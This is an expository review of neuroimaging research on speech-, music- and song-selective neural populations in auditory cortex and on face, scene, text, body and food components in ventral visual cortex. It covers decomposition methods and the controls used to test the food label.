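The first group of listeners had taken no music lessons for five years, but lessons in childhood could still have shaped their auditory cortex. In *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training* (2021), Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues played 192 natural sounds to ten highly trained musicians and ten people with almost no training. They ran a new decomposition and found a music component in both groups. In the untrained group, its response profile and location closely resembled those of the 2015 component. If the component had depended on learning an instrument, it should have been missing from that group.

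Among the new sounds, the music component responded strongly to unfamiliar music, such as Balinese gamelan, and to drumming with rhythm but little melody. The response to drumming is good evidence that the component is not a second pitch detector. With ten people in each group, the study could not rule out a modest effect of musical training on the strength of the selectivity. It also could not rule out an effect of ordinary listening, since people without lessons still hear music all their lives.

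In *Preliminary evidence for selective cortical responses to music in one-month-old infants*, Kosakowski, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2023) scanned 45 sleeping infants between 2 and 12 weeks old, who had had much less time to listen than adults. The infants heard lullabies played on single instruments, mothers talking as if to their babies, and synthetic versions of both. The researchers chose instruments with a pitch range close to that of the mothers' voices and adjusted the recordings so that speech and music had the same average frequency content. Thirty-six infants provided usable data, and 19 of them had a significant response to the sounds.

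In those 19, some voxels outside primary auditory cortex responded more to music than to speech or to either kind of synthetic sound, but not significantly more than to the background noise of the scanner. The other sounds may therefore have lowered the response while music did not. The planned analyses found no equivalent preference for speech, but unplanned ones did. Kosakowski and colleagues call their findings preliminary, which seems right. They compared individual voxels and did not decompose the responses, so they did not show that infants have the adult component. Even a one-month-old has also heard sounds for some time, including before birth.

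A more recent study of infants, *Development of auditory and spontaneous movement responses to music* (Nguyen, Bigand and colleagues, 2026), used electrodes on the scalp. According to PsyPost's *New study reveals how infants brains and bodies respond to music*, 79 infants aged 3, 6 or 12 months heard songs and scrambled versions of them. Brain responses to the music developed over this period, but no age group moved in time with it. Comparing responses to intact and scrambled songs can reveal sensitivity to the order of musical sounds, but not whether any neurons prefer music to speech.

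### Recordings from inside the skull

The evidence from adults so far depends on blood flow, and the evidence for the music component also depends on the decomposition. Recording from electrodes on the surface of the brain removes the first dependence and reduces the second. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the 165 sounds from the 2015 experiment to patients who had electrodes for clinical reasons. They measured activity between 70 and 140 hertz, which is a good indicator of nearby neural firing. Across 15 patients, 272 electrodes gave repeatable responses.

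The new data required a new decomposition. The 2015 algorithm needed weights from thousands of voxels, and 272 electrodes are too few for that. But an electrode follows activity from moment to moment, so each one provided a long response time course for every sound. The model approximated the response of electrode i as

e_i(t) ≈ Σ w_ik r_k(t)

where r_k(t) is the time course of component k and w_ik is its weight in that electrode. Neither could be negative, because sounds almost always raised activity above its level in silence. Each time course consisted of brief bursts of activation, which the model smoothed by an amount that it learned separately for each component. A penalty on the size of the activations kept most of them near zero.

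To choose the number of components, the researchers hid a random fifth of the electrodes' responses to individual sounds and predicted them using different numbers of components. The predictions stopped improving at about 15 components. The researchers focused on ten that were stable, occurred in several patients and also appeared with ordinary NMF.

Two of the ten components responded almost exclusively to speech, whether English or foreign. They responded at different moments within an utterance, possibly because they respond most strongly to different classes of speech sound. Neither responded to laughter or other nonspeech vocal sounds, and a separate component responded to voices in general. The 2015 speech component responded somewhat to nonspeech vocal sounds, so it may have combined neural populations that the electrodes could separate.

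A third component responded strongly to music with or without singing, but also moderately to speech, making it less selective than the 2015 music component. The researchers suspected that the algorithm had not fully separated the speech and music populations, perhaps because few electrodes covered the areas where music selectivity is strongest. To check, instead of decomposing the responses blindly, they searched for a weighted sum of electrodes that responded as nearly as possible to all music and nothing else. They tested each solution on sounds left out of the search. The resulting combination responded strongly to music and not to speech, so the electrodes did contain a purer music signal than the decomposition had extracted.

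The time-averaged electrode components predicted more than 95 percent of the explainable variance in the speech and music components from 2015. The profiles were much the same even though the participants, the type of signal and the statistical assumptions were different. This agreement is the best evidence that independent component analysis did not create the music component.

### A component for singing

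One new component responded to every piece of music with singing and hardly at all to speech or instrumental music. Song contains both words and music, so an electrode near a speech population and a music population will respond strongly to it, but a decomposition can describe that electrode as a sum of two components, without a third. Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore compared the new component's response to song with the sum of its responses to speech and to instrumental music. The response to song was significantly larger, as expected if the neurons respond to a combination of features, such as a melody carried by a voice.

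The researchers repeated the test with synthetic sounds in ten of the patients. They kept the electrode weights fixed and calculated the components' responses to 36 new natural sounds and their matched synthetic versions. The speech, music and song components kept their preferences for the natural sounds and responded much less to the synthetic ones. The test of the song component was small because only two of the new sounds contained singing.

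The researchers checked for selectivity in individual electrodes, without any decomposition. They used part of the data to pick electrodes that preferred one category, then measured the preference in the rest. They found 173 speech-selective electrodes in 14 patients, 11 music-selective electrodes in four patients and 7 song-selective electrodes in three patients. All 18 music and song electrodes showed the same preference in the data not used to pick them. One of the three patients with song-selective electrodes reported no musical training, and the other two had taken music classes for four years at school.

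Song selectivity was not an artifact of the decomposition, because single electrodes also showed it, although much more weakly than the component. When the researchers removed the seven song electrodes and ran the decomposition again, they obtained a nearly identical component from the mixed signals in the remaining electrodes. Removing any one patient also made little difference. But when they removed all three patients with song electrodes, which took out almost half the data, the blind decomposition no longer found a song component, while a search that used the category labels still did. The signal was therefore present in the other patients, but the statistical assumptions were not enough to find it in a small dataset.

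Surgeons place electrodes where a patient needs them, which leaves most of auditory cortex uncovered. Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore mapped the components using fMRI data from the 30 people in the 2015 and 2021 studies, who had heard the same sounds. They averaged each electrode component's response over time to get one number per sound, then calculated how much each component contributed to every voxel. The maps agreed with the electrode weights about as well as the patchy electrode coverage allowed. Song selectivity appeared between the speech and music areas, in the middle and front of the superior temporal gyrus. The song map is less certain than the others because the voxels showed only weak song selectivity and the earlier fMRI components showed none.

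All the singing in the 165 sounds had instrumental backing, so this experiment does not show how the component would respond to an unaccompanied voice. *Discerning the functional networks behind processing of music and speech*, an fMRI study of 33 musicians and non-musicians, used vocal music with and without lyrics and found music-sensitive regions with both. Singing can therefore produce a musical response without words, but that study did not look for a neural population that responds more strongly to singing than to instruments.

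### Do speech and music share their networks?

te Rietmolen, Mercier and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion in *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*. They recorded from electrodes deep in the brains of 18 patients with epilepsy while each patient listened to a story for about ten minutes and to a piece of instrumental music for about as long. They examined six frequency bands from 1 to 120 hertz and compared each recording channel's activity during the story and music with its activity during isolated tones or syllables.

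They called a response shared if it differed from this baseline for at least one of the two recordings and did not differ significantly between them. A response was selective if it was significant for only one recording and differed between the two, and preferred if it was significant for both but stronger for one. About 70 percent of the responsive channels were shared. In the fastest band, which is closest to the signal in the song study, 74 to 86 percent of responses were shared and only 6 to 12 percent were selective. No anatomical region was consistently selective for speech or music. A channel that preferred speech in one band often responded to music in another, and when the researchers considered all the bands together, only about 2 percent of channels remained selective for either.

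The two intracranial studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Norman-Haignere and colleagues | te Rietmolen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 165 two-second clips from many categories | One story and one instrumental piece, about ten minutes each |
| Comparison | Other natural sounds and matched synthetic sounds | Isolated tones or syllables |
| Signal | 70–140 hertz | Six bands from 1 to 120 hertz |
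| Speech-selective means | Significantly more response to speech than to every other category except sung music | A significant response to speech, none to music, and a significant difference |

The definitions explain part of the disagreement. An electrode that responds strongly to speech and moderately to instrumental music can count as speech-selective in the first study but only as speech-preferring in the second. The rule for whole regions was stricter still, because a patient's region counted as selective only if every responsive channel in it was selective for the same category. By this rule, a region with nine speech-selective channels and one shared channel is shared, and so is a region divided evenly between speech-selective and music-selective channels. te Rietmolen and colleagues point out that selective groups of neurons can exist inside an unselective region.

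There is little conflict over music, because the music component was already heavily mixed with others in the 2015 voxels and only 4 percent of the electrodes in the song study were music-selective. Four of the six components in the 2015 study respond to both speech and music, so most of auditory cortex should appear to respond to both when the two categories are compared.

The speech results are harder to reconcile. Almost two thirds of the electrodes in the song study preferred speech, whereas selective and preferred responses together made up at most 26 percent in the fastest band of the other study. Relabelling responses cannot explain that difference. The second study covered much more of the brain, which may explain some of it, because areas outside auditory cortex may respond to anything that holds a listener's attention. It also counted responses as shared whenever it found no significant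 difference, so responses with a small or noisy difference could be included.

The stimuli may matter as much as the definitions. te Rietmolen and colleagues argue that short clips give speech an advantage, because a spoken phrase often lasts less than a second while a melodic phrase lasts about ten times as long. Two seconds of music may not engage the parts of the brain that follow a melody or a groove. If longer music recruits areas that seemed reserved for speech, the earlier experiments would have overestimated how selective those areas are. None of the experiments with matched synthetic sounds used music long enough to rule this out, and the infants' lullabies lasted only 18 seconds.

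In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer noted that tones and syllables do not match the acoustic properties of a story or a piece of music. Another pointed out that a single example of each category might not represent other kinds of music or a foreign language, and that an electrode records thousands of neurons, which could be individually selective even if the channel is not. Te Rietmolen and colleagues replied that long recordings do limit the variety of music, but that only long recordings give people a genuine experience of listening to it. They also saw no obvious way to match the non-acoustic features of speech and music, since a phoneme and a pitch have no common scale.

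The lack of acoustic controls probably does little to weaken the study's main claim. Acoustic differences between the story and the music should create false differences between the responses, so correcting for them would probably make even more channels look shared. A more serious problem is that the study used only speech, music and simple tones. Its results therefore can't show whether a shared channel handles something that speech and music have in common or would respond just as well to other sounds, such as a dog barking.

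Later work has not settled the matter. Osorio and Assaneo (2025), in *Anatomically distinct cortical tracking of music and speech*, reanalysed electrode recordings from 30 people who had watched a film with scenes accompanied by either speech or music. They measured how closely brain activity followed the changing loudness of the sound. The areas that tracked speech and those that tracked music overlapped but behaved differently. *The role of high-amplitude bursts of high-gamma activity* counted how often bursts of activity that spread across the brain included each channel. The channels engaged by speech and by music were widely distributed and partly overlapped. Neither measure tests whether a neural population responds to only one category.

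How much speech and music overlap in a given brain area may also depend on what listeners are doing, especially outside auditory cortex. *The relationship between the neural computations for speech and music perception* combined 80 imaging studies of music with 91 of speech. During passive listening, speech mainly activated the side of the temporal lobe, while music activated an area higher and closer to the middle of the brain. In part of Broca's area, a frontal region important for language, passive listening produced more activity for speech than for music, but this difference disappeared when people had to tell sounds apart.

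There is reasonably strong evidence that auditory cortex contains neural populations that respond much more to speech or to music than to other sounds, but only weak evidence that whole anatomical regions serve just one of the two. Researchers could test the remaining disagreement directly by playing both the short clips and the long recordings to the same patients and applying both definitions to the same electrodes.

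### The lack of causal evidence

None of these experiments changed the activity of the neurons they measured, so they do not show whether those neurons are necessary for perceiving music or song. Even a component that responds only to song may contribute little to perceiving it. Patients who lose the ability to perceive music after brain damage provide some causal evidence, but the area damaged by a stroke does not match the boundaries of a component.

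Norman-Haignere and colleagues proposed stimulating electrodes with large weights on the music or song component, then recording activity in connected areas and asking patients what they hear. If the song component has the role its profile suggests, stimulation should alter the perception of singing much more than that of speech or instrumental music. The experiment would be difficult because only seven electrodes in three patients were selective for song. Most electrodes that contribute to the component also record from neurons selective for speech or music, which the current would affect too.

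## Faces, scenes, text, bodies and food from thousands of photographs

Norman-Haignere and colleagues had no established music area to compare with their music component. The ventral visual pathway allows a stricter check because it has known areas for faces, scenes, bodies and written words, which a sound method should recover from unlabelled responses. Khosla and colleagues ran this test in 2022 and found all four selectivities, along with an unexpected component that responded most to pictures of food.

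### The Natural Scenes Dataset

The brain responses came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection of fMRI data. Eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner and saw 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Participants kept their eyes on the centre and reported whether they had seen each image before. The voxels were 1.8 millimetres on a side.

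The photographs came from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a Microsoft database of everyday scenes with labeled objects. According to *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, the images cover 80 COCO categories. The fMRI dataset's designers set aside 1,000 images for all eight participants to see and gave each a separate set of about 9,000 others. They planned to show every image three times, but four participants did not complete all their sessions (*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, 2026). Khosla and colleagues used only images that a participant had seen three times, which left 10,000 for each of the four people who finished and 5,445 for each of the others. All eight had seen 515 of the shared images three times.

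For each person, the researchers selected the high-level part of the ventral pathway, which contained about 6,500 to 9,600 voxels. They standardized each voxel's responses within each session, because the overall signal varies from day to day, and then averaged the three showings of each image. They then subtracted each voxel's lowest response from all its responses so that the table contained no negative numbers. A zero therefore marks a voxel's weakest response to any photograph, which is not necessarily its resting level.

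### Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization

The researchers used a Bayesian form of NMF, which combines the rule against negative numbers with explicit probabilities. Its model is the one from the first section with an error term:

D = RW + E

R and W are again the response profiles and voxel weights, and E is whatever the components fail to reproduce. The model treats each entry of E as a draw from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². For image s and voxel v, this gives the likelihood

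p(D | R, W, σ²) = Π N(D_sv; (RW)_sv, σ²)

Each entry of R and W also has an exponential prior, a statement of how probable its values are before anyone looks at the data:

p(R_sc) = ρ exp(−ρR_sc) and p(W_cv) = γ exp(−γW_cv), for values of at least zero

An exponential distribution is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. It makes small values more probable than large ones and rules out negative values altogether. If ρ and γ are the same for all entries and σ² is fixed, the most probable R and W are the ones that minimize

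(1/2σ²) Σ (D_sv − (RW)_sv)² + ρ Σ R_sc + γ Σ W_cv

The first term penalizes a poor fit. The other two penalize every unit of response or weight, so entries that do little to improve the fit shrink toward zero.

To find probable values, the researchers used a sampling algorithm that Schmidt, Winther and Hansen had published in 2009. It redraws the entries in turn while holding the others fixed. Suppose that it has reached the weight of component c in one voxel, and that e_s is the part of the voxel's response to image s that the other components leave unexplained. The new weight comes from a bell curve cut off at zero, with

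mean = (Σ R_sc e_s − γσ²) / Σ R_sc²

variance = σ² / Σ R_sc²

The prior adds the term γσ², which lowers the mean below the ordinary least-squares estimate. If the component's profile has little in common with the unexplained response, the mean falls below zero and the draw will probably be very small. The algorithm updates the profiles and the noise variance in a similar way. After many rounds, its draws concentrate on factorizations that are probable given the data.

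The prior reduces the rotation ambiguity but does not remove it. In the earlier example with three sounds, if we scale each component to minimize the penalty, the two real populations and the false pair of music and speech components have exactly the same penalty, and all the blends between them have a higher one. The prior would therefore rule out the blends but not the false pair. Adding drumming ruled out the false pair in that example, and thousands of varied photographs should exclude many more false answers than 165 sounds can.

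Khosla and colleagues had first tried the ICA method from the sound study. The resulting components had both positive and negative responses and weights, and reversing a component's sign did not make both mostly positive. NMF rules out such components and, unlike ICA, does not require populations that share tissue to be statistically independent. The Bayesian version also offers a principled way to choose the number of components. In simulations by Marvi and colleagues, it recovered sparsity in both the profiles and the weights, whereas another sparse form of NMF did so in only one.

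These are good reasons, although the researchers chose NMF partly because their ICA results were hard to interpret. They also argue that pictures usually raise activity in the ventral pathway, but this supports non-negative profiles less than it seems to, because they set the zero point themselves when they shifted the data.

### From twenty components to five

The researchers chose the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores how closely a model fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each parameter it estimates. The best number was between 15 and 20 for every participant, and the researchers used 20 for all of them. The criterion relies on the model's assumption that errors in different voxels are unrelated. In real scans, neighbouring voxels share some noise, so a few of the 20 components may describe noise.

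Sampling starts from random values, and different starts can lead to different answers, so the researchers ran the algorithm 50 times on each person's data. This produced 1,000 response profiles per person. To combine the profiles, they adapted a consensus procedure from gene-expression research. It discards profiles that have no close match in other runs, sorts the rest into 20 clusters, and takes the median of each cluster as the final profile. To get the weights for each final profile, the researchers found its closest match in every run, scaled that match's weights to add up to 1, and averaged them across runs. This procedure removes components that depend on particular starting values, but not errors that the model makes in every run.

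Khosla and colleagues had decomposed each person's data separately, so they next looked for components that different people had in common. They compared the components' responses to the shared images. With four people and 20 components each, there are 160,000 ways to choose one component from every person. For each combination, they averaged the six correlations between pairs of people. They kept the combination with the highest average, removed its four components, and repeated the search with the remaining 19 from each person. Agreement dropped sharply after five rounds. The first five sets of components had a mean and median correlation above 0.5, and they analysed only those.

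A search through so many combinations will pick out the best-looking matches, so the study's two-phase design is important. The researchers first analysed only the four people who had completed every session. They presented those results at a conference, then publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before analysing the other four. The same five components ranked highest in the second group, and their responses to the shared images correlated strongly with those from the first. The food component ranked third in both groups.

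The registered replication protects well against a chance finding and against choosing a method for its pleasing results. For example, the researchers registered the switch from ICA to NMF before they looked at the second group's data. But both groups were scanned in the same scanner and saw photographs from the same database. The replication therefore shows that the components generalize to new people, but it doesn't show whether they generalize to other kinds of image.

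The five components from the first group explained about half of the replicable variance in the second group's reliable voxels, which made up 46 percent of the ventral pathway. The six auditory components explained over 80 percent, but they were tested on the same people they were derived from, which is an easier test. Some of the remaining replicable variance in the visual voxels may reflect finer distinctions within the face, body and scene areas, and some may come from components that differ from person to person.

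### Four familiar components and a new one

The researchers labeled each component by looking at the 25 images that produced the strongest response in it. To check the labels, they asked online participants to rate how prominent faces, bodies, text or food were in each shared image, on a scale from 0 to 9, and averaged five people's scores. Ratings did not work for scenes because almost every photograph shows a scene of some kind, so two experts on scene-selective cortex who had no part in the study predicted how strongly each image would drive that area.

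| Component | Strongest responses | Source of ratings | Location of the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenes | Two experts | Scene-selective areas |
| 2 | Faces | Online participants | Fusiform face area and other face areas, more on the right |
| 3 | Food | Online participants | Patches that vary between people |
| 4 | Words and strings of symbols | Online participants | Visual word form area, more on the left |
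| 5 | Whole bodies and body parts | Online participants | Extrastriate body area and parts of the fusiform face area |

The ratings correlated strongly with the responses of the matching components. Unlike the public ratings, the experts' predictions draw on what the experts already knew about the brain. They test the method by showing that Component 1 behaves as scene-selective cortex should.

The NSD also includes a conventional localizer scan for each person, with faces, places, bodies, characters and objects. The researchers compared each component's voxel weights with the localizer's map of its preferred category and found that they agreed well. This is the most convincing part of the validation, because the localizer used separate scans and a simple contrast but still matched the blind decomposition on both the categories and their locations. That agreement makes it hard to dismiss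 the four components as artifacts of NMF.

The weights of all five components had a tall peak and a long tail of high values, like those in the 2015 sound study. This is weaker evidence of a sparse anatomy than it was there, because the exponential prior used here favours that shape. The food component was less sparse than the scene, face and text components, and its location was less consistent across people. It resembled the body component on both measures. No localizer existed for food, because nobody had established a food-selective area in visual cortex. Separate tests are needed to show whether the component responds to food itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

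Khosla and colleagues report that none of the five components showed the selectivity other researchers had proposed for animals, for small objects and tools, or for stubby or spiky shapes. Animals are common in the photographs, so the algorithm had plenty of opportunity to find a population selective for them. Tools are a less clear case. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* points out that the images include scissors and various utensils, yet none of three studies of food selectivity in the NSD reported a preference for tools. The strongest responses to tools often occur on the side of the brain, outside the region that Khosla and colleagues decomposed.

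### Did the photographs create the components?

An algorithm might produce a food component because the dataset contains many pictures of food, even if the brain has no selective response to it. Khosla and colleagues reply that most people spend at least an hour a day on activities that involve faces, places, bodies, text and food, so these categories are probably not over-represented compared with ordinary life. They also note that the food component appeared in all eight people, even though each saw mostly different photographs. This is only modest evidence that the component doesn't depend on the choice of stimuli, because all the photographs came from COCO.

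The researchers therefore looked at BOLD5000, a separate dataset from four people. *A Survey on fMRI-based Brain Decoding for Reconstructing Multimodal Stimuli* (2025) gives its size as 4,916 images, drawn from COCO and two other databases, SUN and ImageNet. Three of the four people had seen the 1,000 shared NSD images, and the fourth had seen 594 of them. Khosla and colleagues took the average response r of the food component to these images and searched for non-negative voxel weights w that would reproduce it from the new data:

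minimize ‖r − Dwᵀ‖², with every weight at least zero

They then applied the weights to images that no NSD participant had seen. The resulting component responded more to food. They found no preference for food when they repeated the procedure in early visual areas or in visual areas on the side and top of the brain.

This shows that the food response exists in another group of people, and that one can't produce it by weighting voxels from just any visual area. However, the researchers located a component whose profile they already had and did not factorize the BOLD5000 responses, so the result does not show that factorization would have found a food component in that dataset. The new test images also came from COCO, because the researchers needed its food labels, so the test did not cover a different kind of photograph.

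Stronger evidence comes from applying the algorithm to different responses to the same photographs. The researchers repeated the analysis in early visual cortex, in the lateral and dorsal pathways along the side and top of the brain, and in the early layers of an artificial neural network. They found no food component in any of these. Marvi and colleagues later found components in the lateral pathway for group interactions, implied motion and hand actions, and in the dorsal pathway for scenes and implied motion. If the composition of the image set determined the components, they should have been similar everywhere. Early network layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges and colours, so the lack of a food component there also suggests that food does not stand out in the images at that level. This is weaker evidence about a system that recognizes objects, in which food pictures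 might form a cluster simply because there are many of them.

The most direct test used a smaller set of images with equal numbers from nine categories: faces, food, airplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles. For each of the four people from the first phase, the set had between 182 and 207 images per category. The researchers made the test hard for food by choosing food images that varied as much as possible. The other categories, except faces, were visually uniform, which should have made components for them easy to find. The researchers then reran the NMF analysis and measured how well the best component for each category picked out its images. In every person, the components for faces and food were the most selective, and the other seven categories scored much lower.

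Many similar pictures are therefore not enough to create a category-selective component. The test is less decisive about whether the other seven categories have any special representation. The information criterion gave only seven components for this smaller dataset, too few for each of the nine categories to have its own. Some categories may also have shared a component. If one component responded equally to horses, elephants and giraffes and to nothing else, its correlation with any one of those categories would be at most 0.5. A low correlation for giraffes therefore can't rule out a component for large animals, although the full analysis did not find an animal component either.

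Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) raised a broader concern about the NSD in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. They examined why some programs that reconstruct what a person saw from fMRI do so well on this dataset. They used an AI model called CLIP to convert the images' captions into numerical features, then plotted these in two dimensions. The images fell into about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Many test images closely resembled training images, even in layout. The reconstruction programs did much worse on another dataset whose test images came from new categories. When the researchers removed a whole cluster from the training images, the predictions for that cluster usually fell into other clusters, and the rate of correct identification was often zero.

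These experiments concern reconstruction, but the clusters also affect decomposition. Suppose that some neurons respond to a property that varies gradually, such as how much an object looks like something one could pick up. If the images were spread evenly along that range, the responses would rise gradually. If the photographs show either plates of food or distant trains, with little in between, the same neurons will appear to respond to a category. The clusters also weaken the argument based on agreement between participants, because two people who saw different photographs may still have seen much the same things.

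But clustering can't by itself explain why these five components emerged, because only a few kinds of content among the roughly 40 clusters have a consistent component. Airplanes and giraffes, two of the examples that Shirakawa and colleagues give, were also in the nine-category test and did not produce one. Clustering is more of a concern for what the component labels mean and for which components are missing, since the analysis could easily have missed a neural population that prefers something rare in COCO. The setting also seems to matter for food. *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) located the component in six new people but found no preference for food when the objects appeared alone on a white background.

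More photographs of the same kind would not solve this problem. In an abstract from the 2025 CCN conference session *Visual Processing in Brains and Models I*, Johannes Roth and Martin Hebart compared existing neuroimaging datasets with 120 million natural photographs from the web. The existing datasets covered only a restricted part of the range of images in the web collection. A moderately sized set of images supported good generalization if it came from a sufficiently diverse pool, and the pool's diversity mattered more than the exact sampling method. The Vision Sciences Society's *Scene Perception* describes a newer dataset, LAION-fMRI, which takes most of its images from this larger collection and adds abstract shapes and visual illusions. Decomposing the LAION-fMRI responses would be a much stronger test of the five components than another analysis of responses to COCO photographs.

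### Food in the component and in its voxels

Khosla and colleagues suspected that Kanwisher and Downing's earlier search had missed food selectivity because food-selective neurons share voxels with other populations, as music-selective neurons do in auditory cortex. To check, they compared the food component with the average response of the 1 percent of voxels with the largest weights on it (about 65 to 96 per person). They measured selectivity as the correlation between the response to the 515 shared images and the rated prominence of food. The mean was 0.53 for the component and 0.41 for the voxels, and the component scored higher in every participant. For faces, the same comparison showed no significant difference.

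A fall from 0.53 to 0.41 is about what one would expect if 40 percent of the variation in those voxels came from sources unrelated to food. Some of that could be scanner noise, because the component draws on thousands of voxels and the average on fewer than a hundred. But the face average used just as few voxels and showed no fall, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason. The comparison suggests that face-selective neurons dominate the most face-selective voxels, while even the most food-selective voxels mix food-selective neurons with others. This fits the fact that a simple contrast was enough to find the face area.

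Mixing probably isn't the only reason that earlier researchers missed selectivity for food. A correlation of 0.41 in ordinary voxels is large enough to detect, and Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified two food-selective regions in the same eight people in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*. They credit more sensitive modern experimental designs and statistical methods. With thousands of photographs per person, even partly mixed voxels show a preference for food that an older experiment with far fewer images could have missed.

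## Is the food component selective for food?

The 25 photographs that led Khosla and colleagues to label the component "food" mostly showed prepared food, such as a slice of pizza, but some showed raw broccoli, carrots or bananas. The same images tended to have warm, saturated colours, curved shapes and rich texture. Photographs of food also tend to include plates, tables and people about to eat. A component that responded to any of these features, rather than to food itself, could have responded most strongly to much the same 25 photographs.

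### Controls on measured responses

The researchers first calculated measures of colour, curvature and texture for each photograph. These included object-colour probability, which estimates how likely a hue is to belong to an object and runs roughly from cool colours to warm ones. They then used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing what other measures can predict. After they removed the effects of all the visual measures, the component's response still correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings of how prominent food was. When they instead removed the effect of the food ratings, the response correlated with object-colour probability at only 0.16. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the leftover variation each measure accounts for, about 34 percent for food and under 3 percent for object colour.

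The food component's response did not correlate significantly with ratings of how pleasant or exciting the images were. Those ratings covered only 100 images, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.2.

Partial correlations remove only the features that were measured, and they can miss combinations such as "reddish and round". Khosla and colleagues therefore used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network whose last convolutional layer represents which visual features an image contains and roughly where they are. Among the photographs each participant viewed, they looked for pairs, one with food and one without, that produced similar activity in this layer. In every participant, the component responded more to the food images. It also responded more to cool-coloured food than to warm-coloured images of other things, which would not be expected if warm colour were driving the response.

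In another test, the researchers picked a set of food photographs and a set of non-food photographs, each as varied as possible in AlexNet's features. A linear classifier, which sorts images by a weighted sum of those features, could not separate the two sets with more than 53 percent accuracy, yet the component responded more to the food. This is good evidence that the component does not simply add up features of the kind AlexNet detects, although a classifier trained on more images might have done better.

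These controls make it unlikely that colour, curvature or texture explains most of the response. They do not separate food from its surroundings, because every image was a photograph of an everyday scene. Even a cool-coloured food such as green salad usually appears in a bowl on a table.

### Predictions from a model of the component

The 2022 study's other checks on the food label involved no new brain measurements. Khosla and colleagues built an encoding model that predicts the component's response to an image from the image features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They fitted the model to four participants and tested it on the other four, using the 515 shared images, which they had left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the measured responses.

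The researchers then ran all 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a large database of labelled images, through the model. The 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted responses all showed food. When they converted the database to greyscale, the top 1,000 were again all food, and the predictions for the colour and greyscale versions correlated at 0.98.

The researchers also tested the model on pairs of food and non-food images that look alike. In 1999, Downing and Kanwisher compared brain responses to 15 pairs of similar food and non-food textures. They found no preference for food and rejected the idea of a food-selective area. The model predicted a higher response to the food in those pairs, and in 12 new hand-picked pairs, such as a banana and a yellow crescent moon. Both results held in greyscale.

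The ImageNet result shows that no other category produces a stronger response in the model than food does, but not that the model responds strongly to food in general. The top 1,000 pictures are less than 0.1% of the dataset. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures in each of its 1,000 categories, so pictures of a few dishes could fill the list.

The model was also trained on photographs in which food almost always had a setting, so the training data gave little evidence of whether the setting mattered. CLIP's training on captions probably gives it features that represent food in general. A model that relies on those features could predict a preference for every kind of food picture even if the brain has no such preference. The predictions are best treated as hypotheses to test with new scans. The prediction about greyscale photographs later held up, but an experiment with isolated objects gave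 a less favourable result.

### Two other analyses of the same scans

Two other teams found food selectivity in the Natural Scenes Dataset at about the same time, without decomposing voxels into components. Jain and colleagues relabelled the 1,000 shared images by hand because the database's labels left out details such as whether a human face was visible. They recorded where each scene was, what it contained and how far away it appeared. They fitted a linear model to each voxel and compared the weight on food with the weights on all the other labels. Voxels that preferred food formed two strips, one on each side of the fusiform face area.

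The researchers controlled for viewing distance because people usually see food within arm's reach, and parts of visual cortex respond to reachable spaces. The strips remained when they removed every image at reaching distance, and also when they removed every close-up. In the roughly 9,000 other images each person saw, adding 13 food labels to a model with 67 non-food labels improved its predictions in much the same places.

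Jain and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the responses to food images within these strips. The first principal component explained 34 percent of the variation and seemed to reflect how prominent the food was. The second (13 percent) separated close-ups of food from wider views of places such as kitchens or markets, and the third (11 percent) separated meals with many people from meals with few. The setting therefore affects how strongly these voxels respond to food, even if it doesn't explain why they respond to food at all.

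In *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2023) correlated each voxel's response with the average colour saturation of the photographs, after adjusting for brightness. The voxels that preferred saturated images formed two streams that began in V4, an area important for colour, and ran forward on either side of the fusiform face area. The images that excited these streams most had warm colours and round objects, and many showed bananas, doughnuts or pizzas.

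The researchers then predicted the responses from six measures, including saturation, colour warmth and the number of pixels that showed food. The number of food pixels was the best predictor in both streams, both hemispheres and all eight people. It was also the best predictor for 69 to 92 percent of individual voxels, depending on the region, while saturation was best for at most 7 percent. All six measures together explained only 11 to 15 percent of the variance in a region's average response. The unexplained variance includes a lot of scanner noise, but also much of what these regions do.

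When Pennock and colleagues compared food and non-food images with matching ranges of colour saturation, food affected responses more than saturation did, but more saturated images still produced somewhat higher responses. Khosla and colleagues found a similar link when they mapped how strongly each voxel responded to saturation in images without food. This map correlated at about 0.4 with the food component's weights, more than with any other component's.

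Neurons that recognize food might use colour because it helps identify some foods. Khosla and colleagues cite a patient who had lost colour vision through brain damage. He could recognize peas and bananas by size and shape, but an omelette looked to him like meat. Scans of adults can't show whether the food response developed in tissue that already favoured colour or the preference for colour came from learning about food.

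Attention is another possible explanation, since food is interesting to look at, but faces and bodies also attract attention and the food regions responded less to them. Pennock and colleagues add that bears and stop signs, which also stand out, were not among the objects that evoked the strongest responses.

The agreement between the three teams shows that the finding does not depend on one method of analysis. It is much weaker evidence that the finding applies to other people and pictures, because all three analysed responses from the same eight people viewing photographs from the same database. *Cross-Species and Cross-Modality Studies of Food-Specific Brain Regions* also criticises the narrow range of datasets behind the human findings.

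### A retest in six new people

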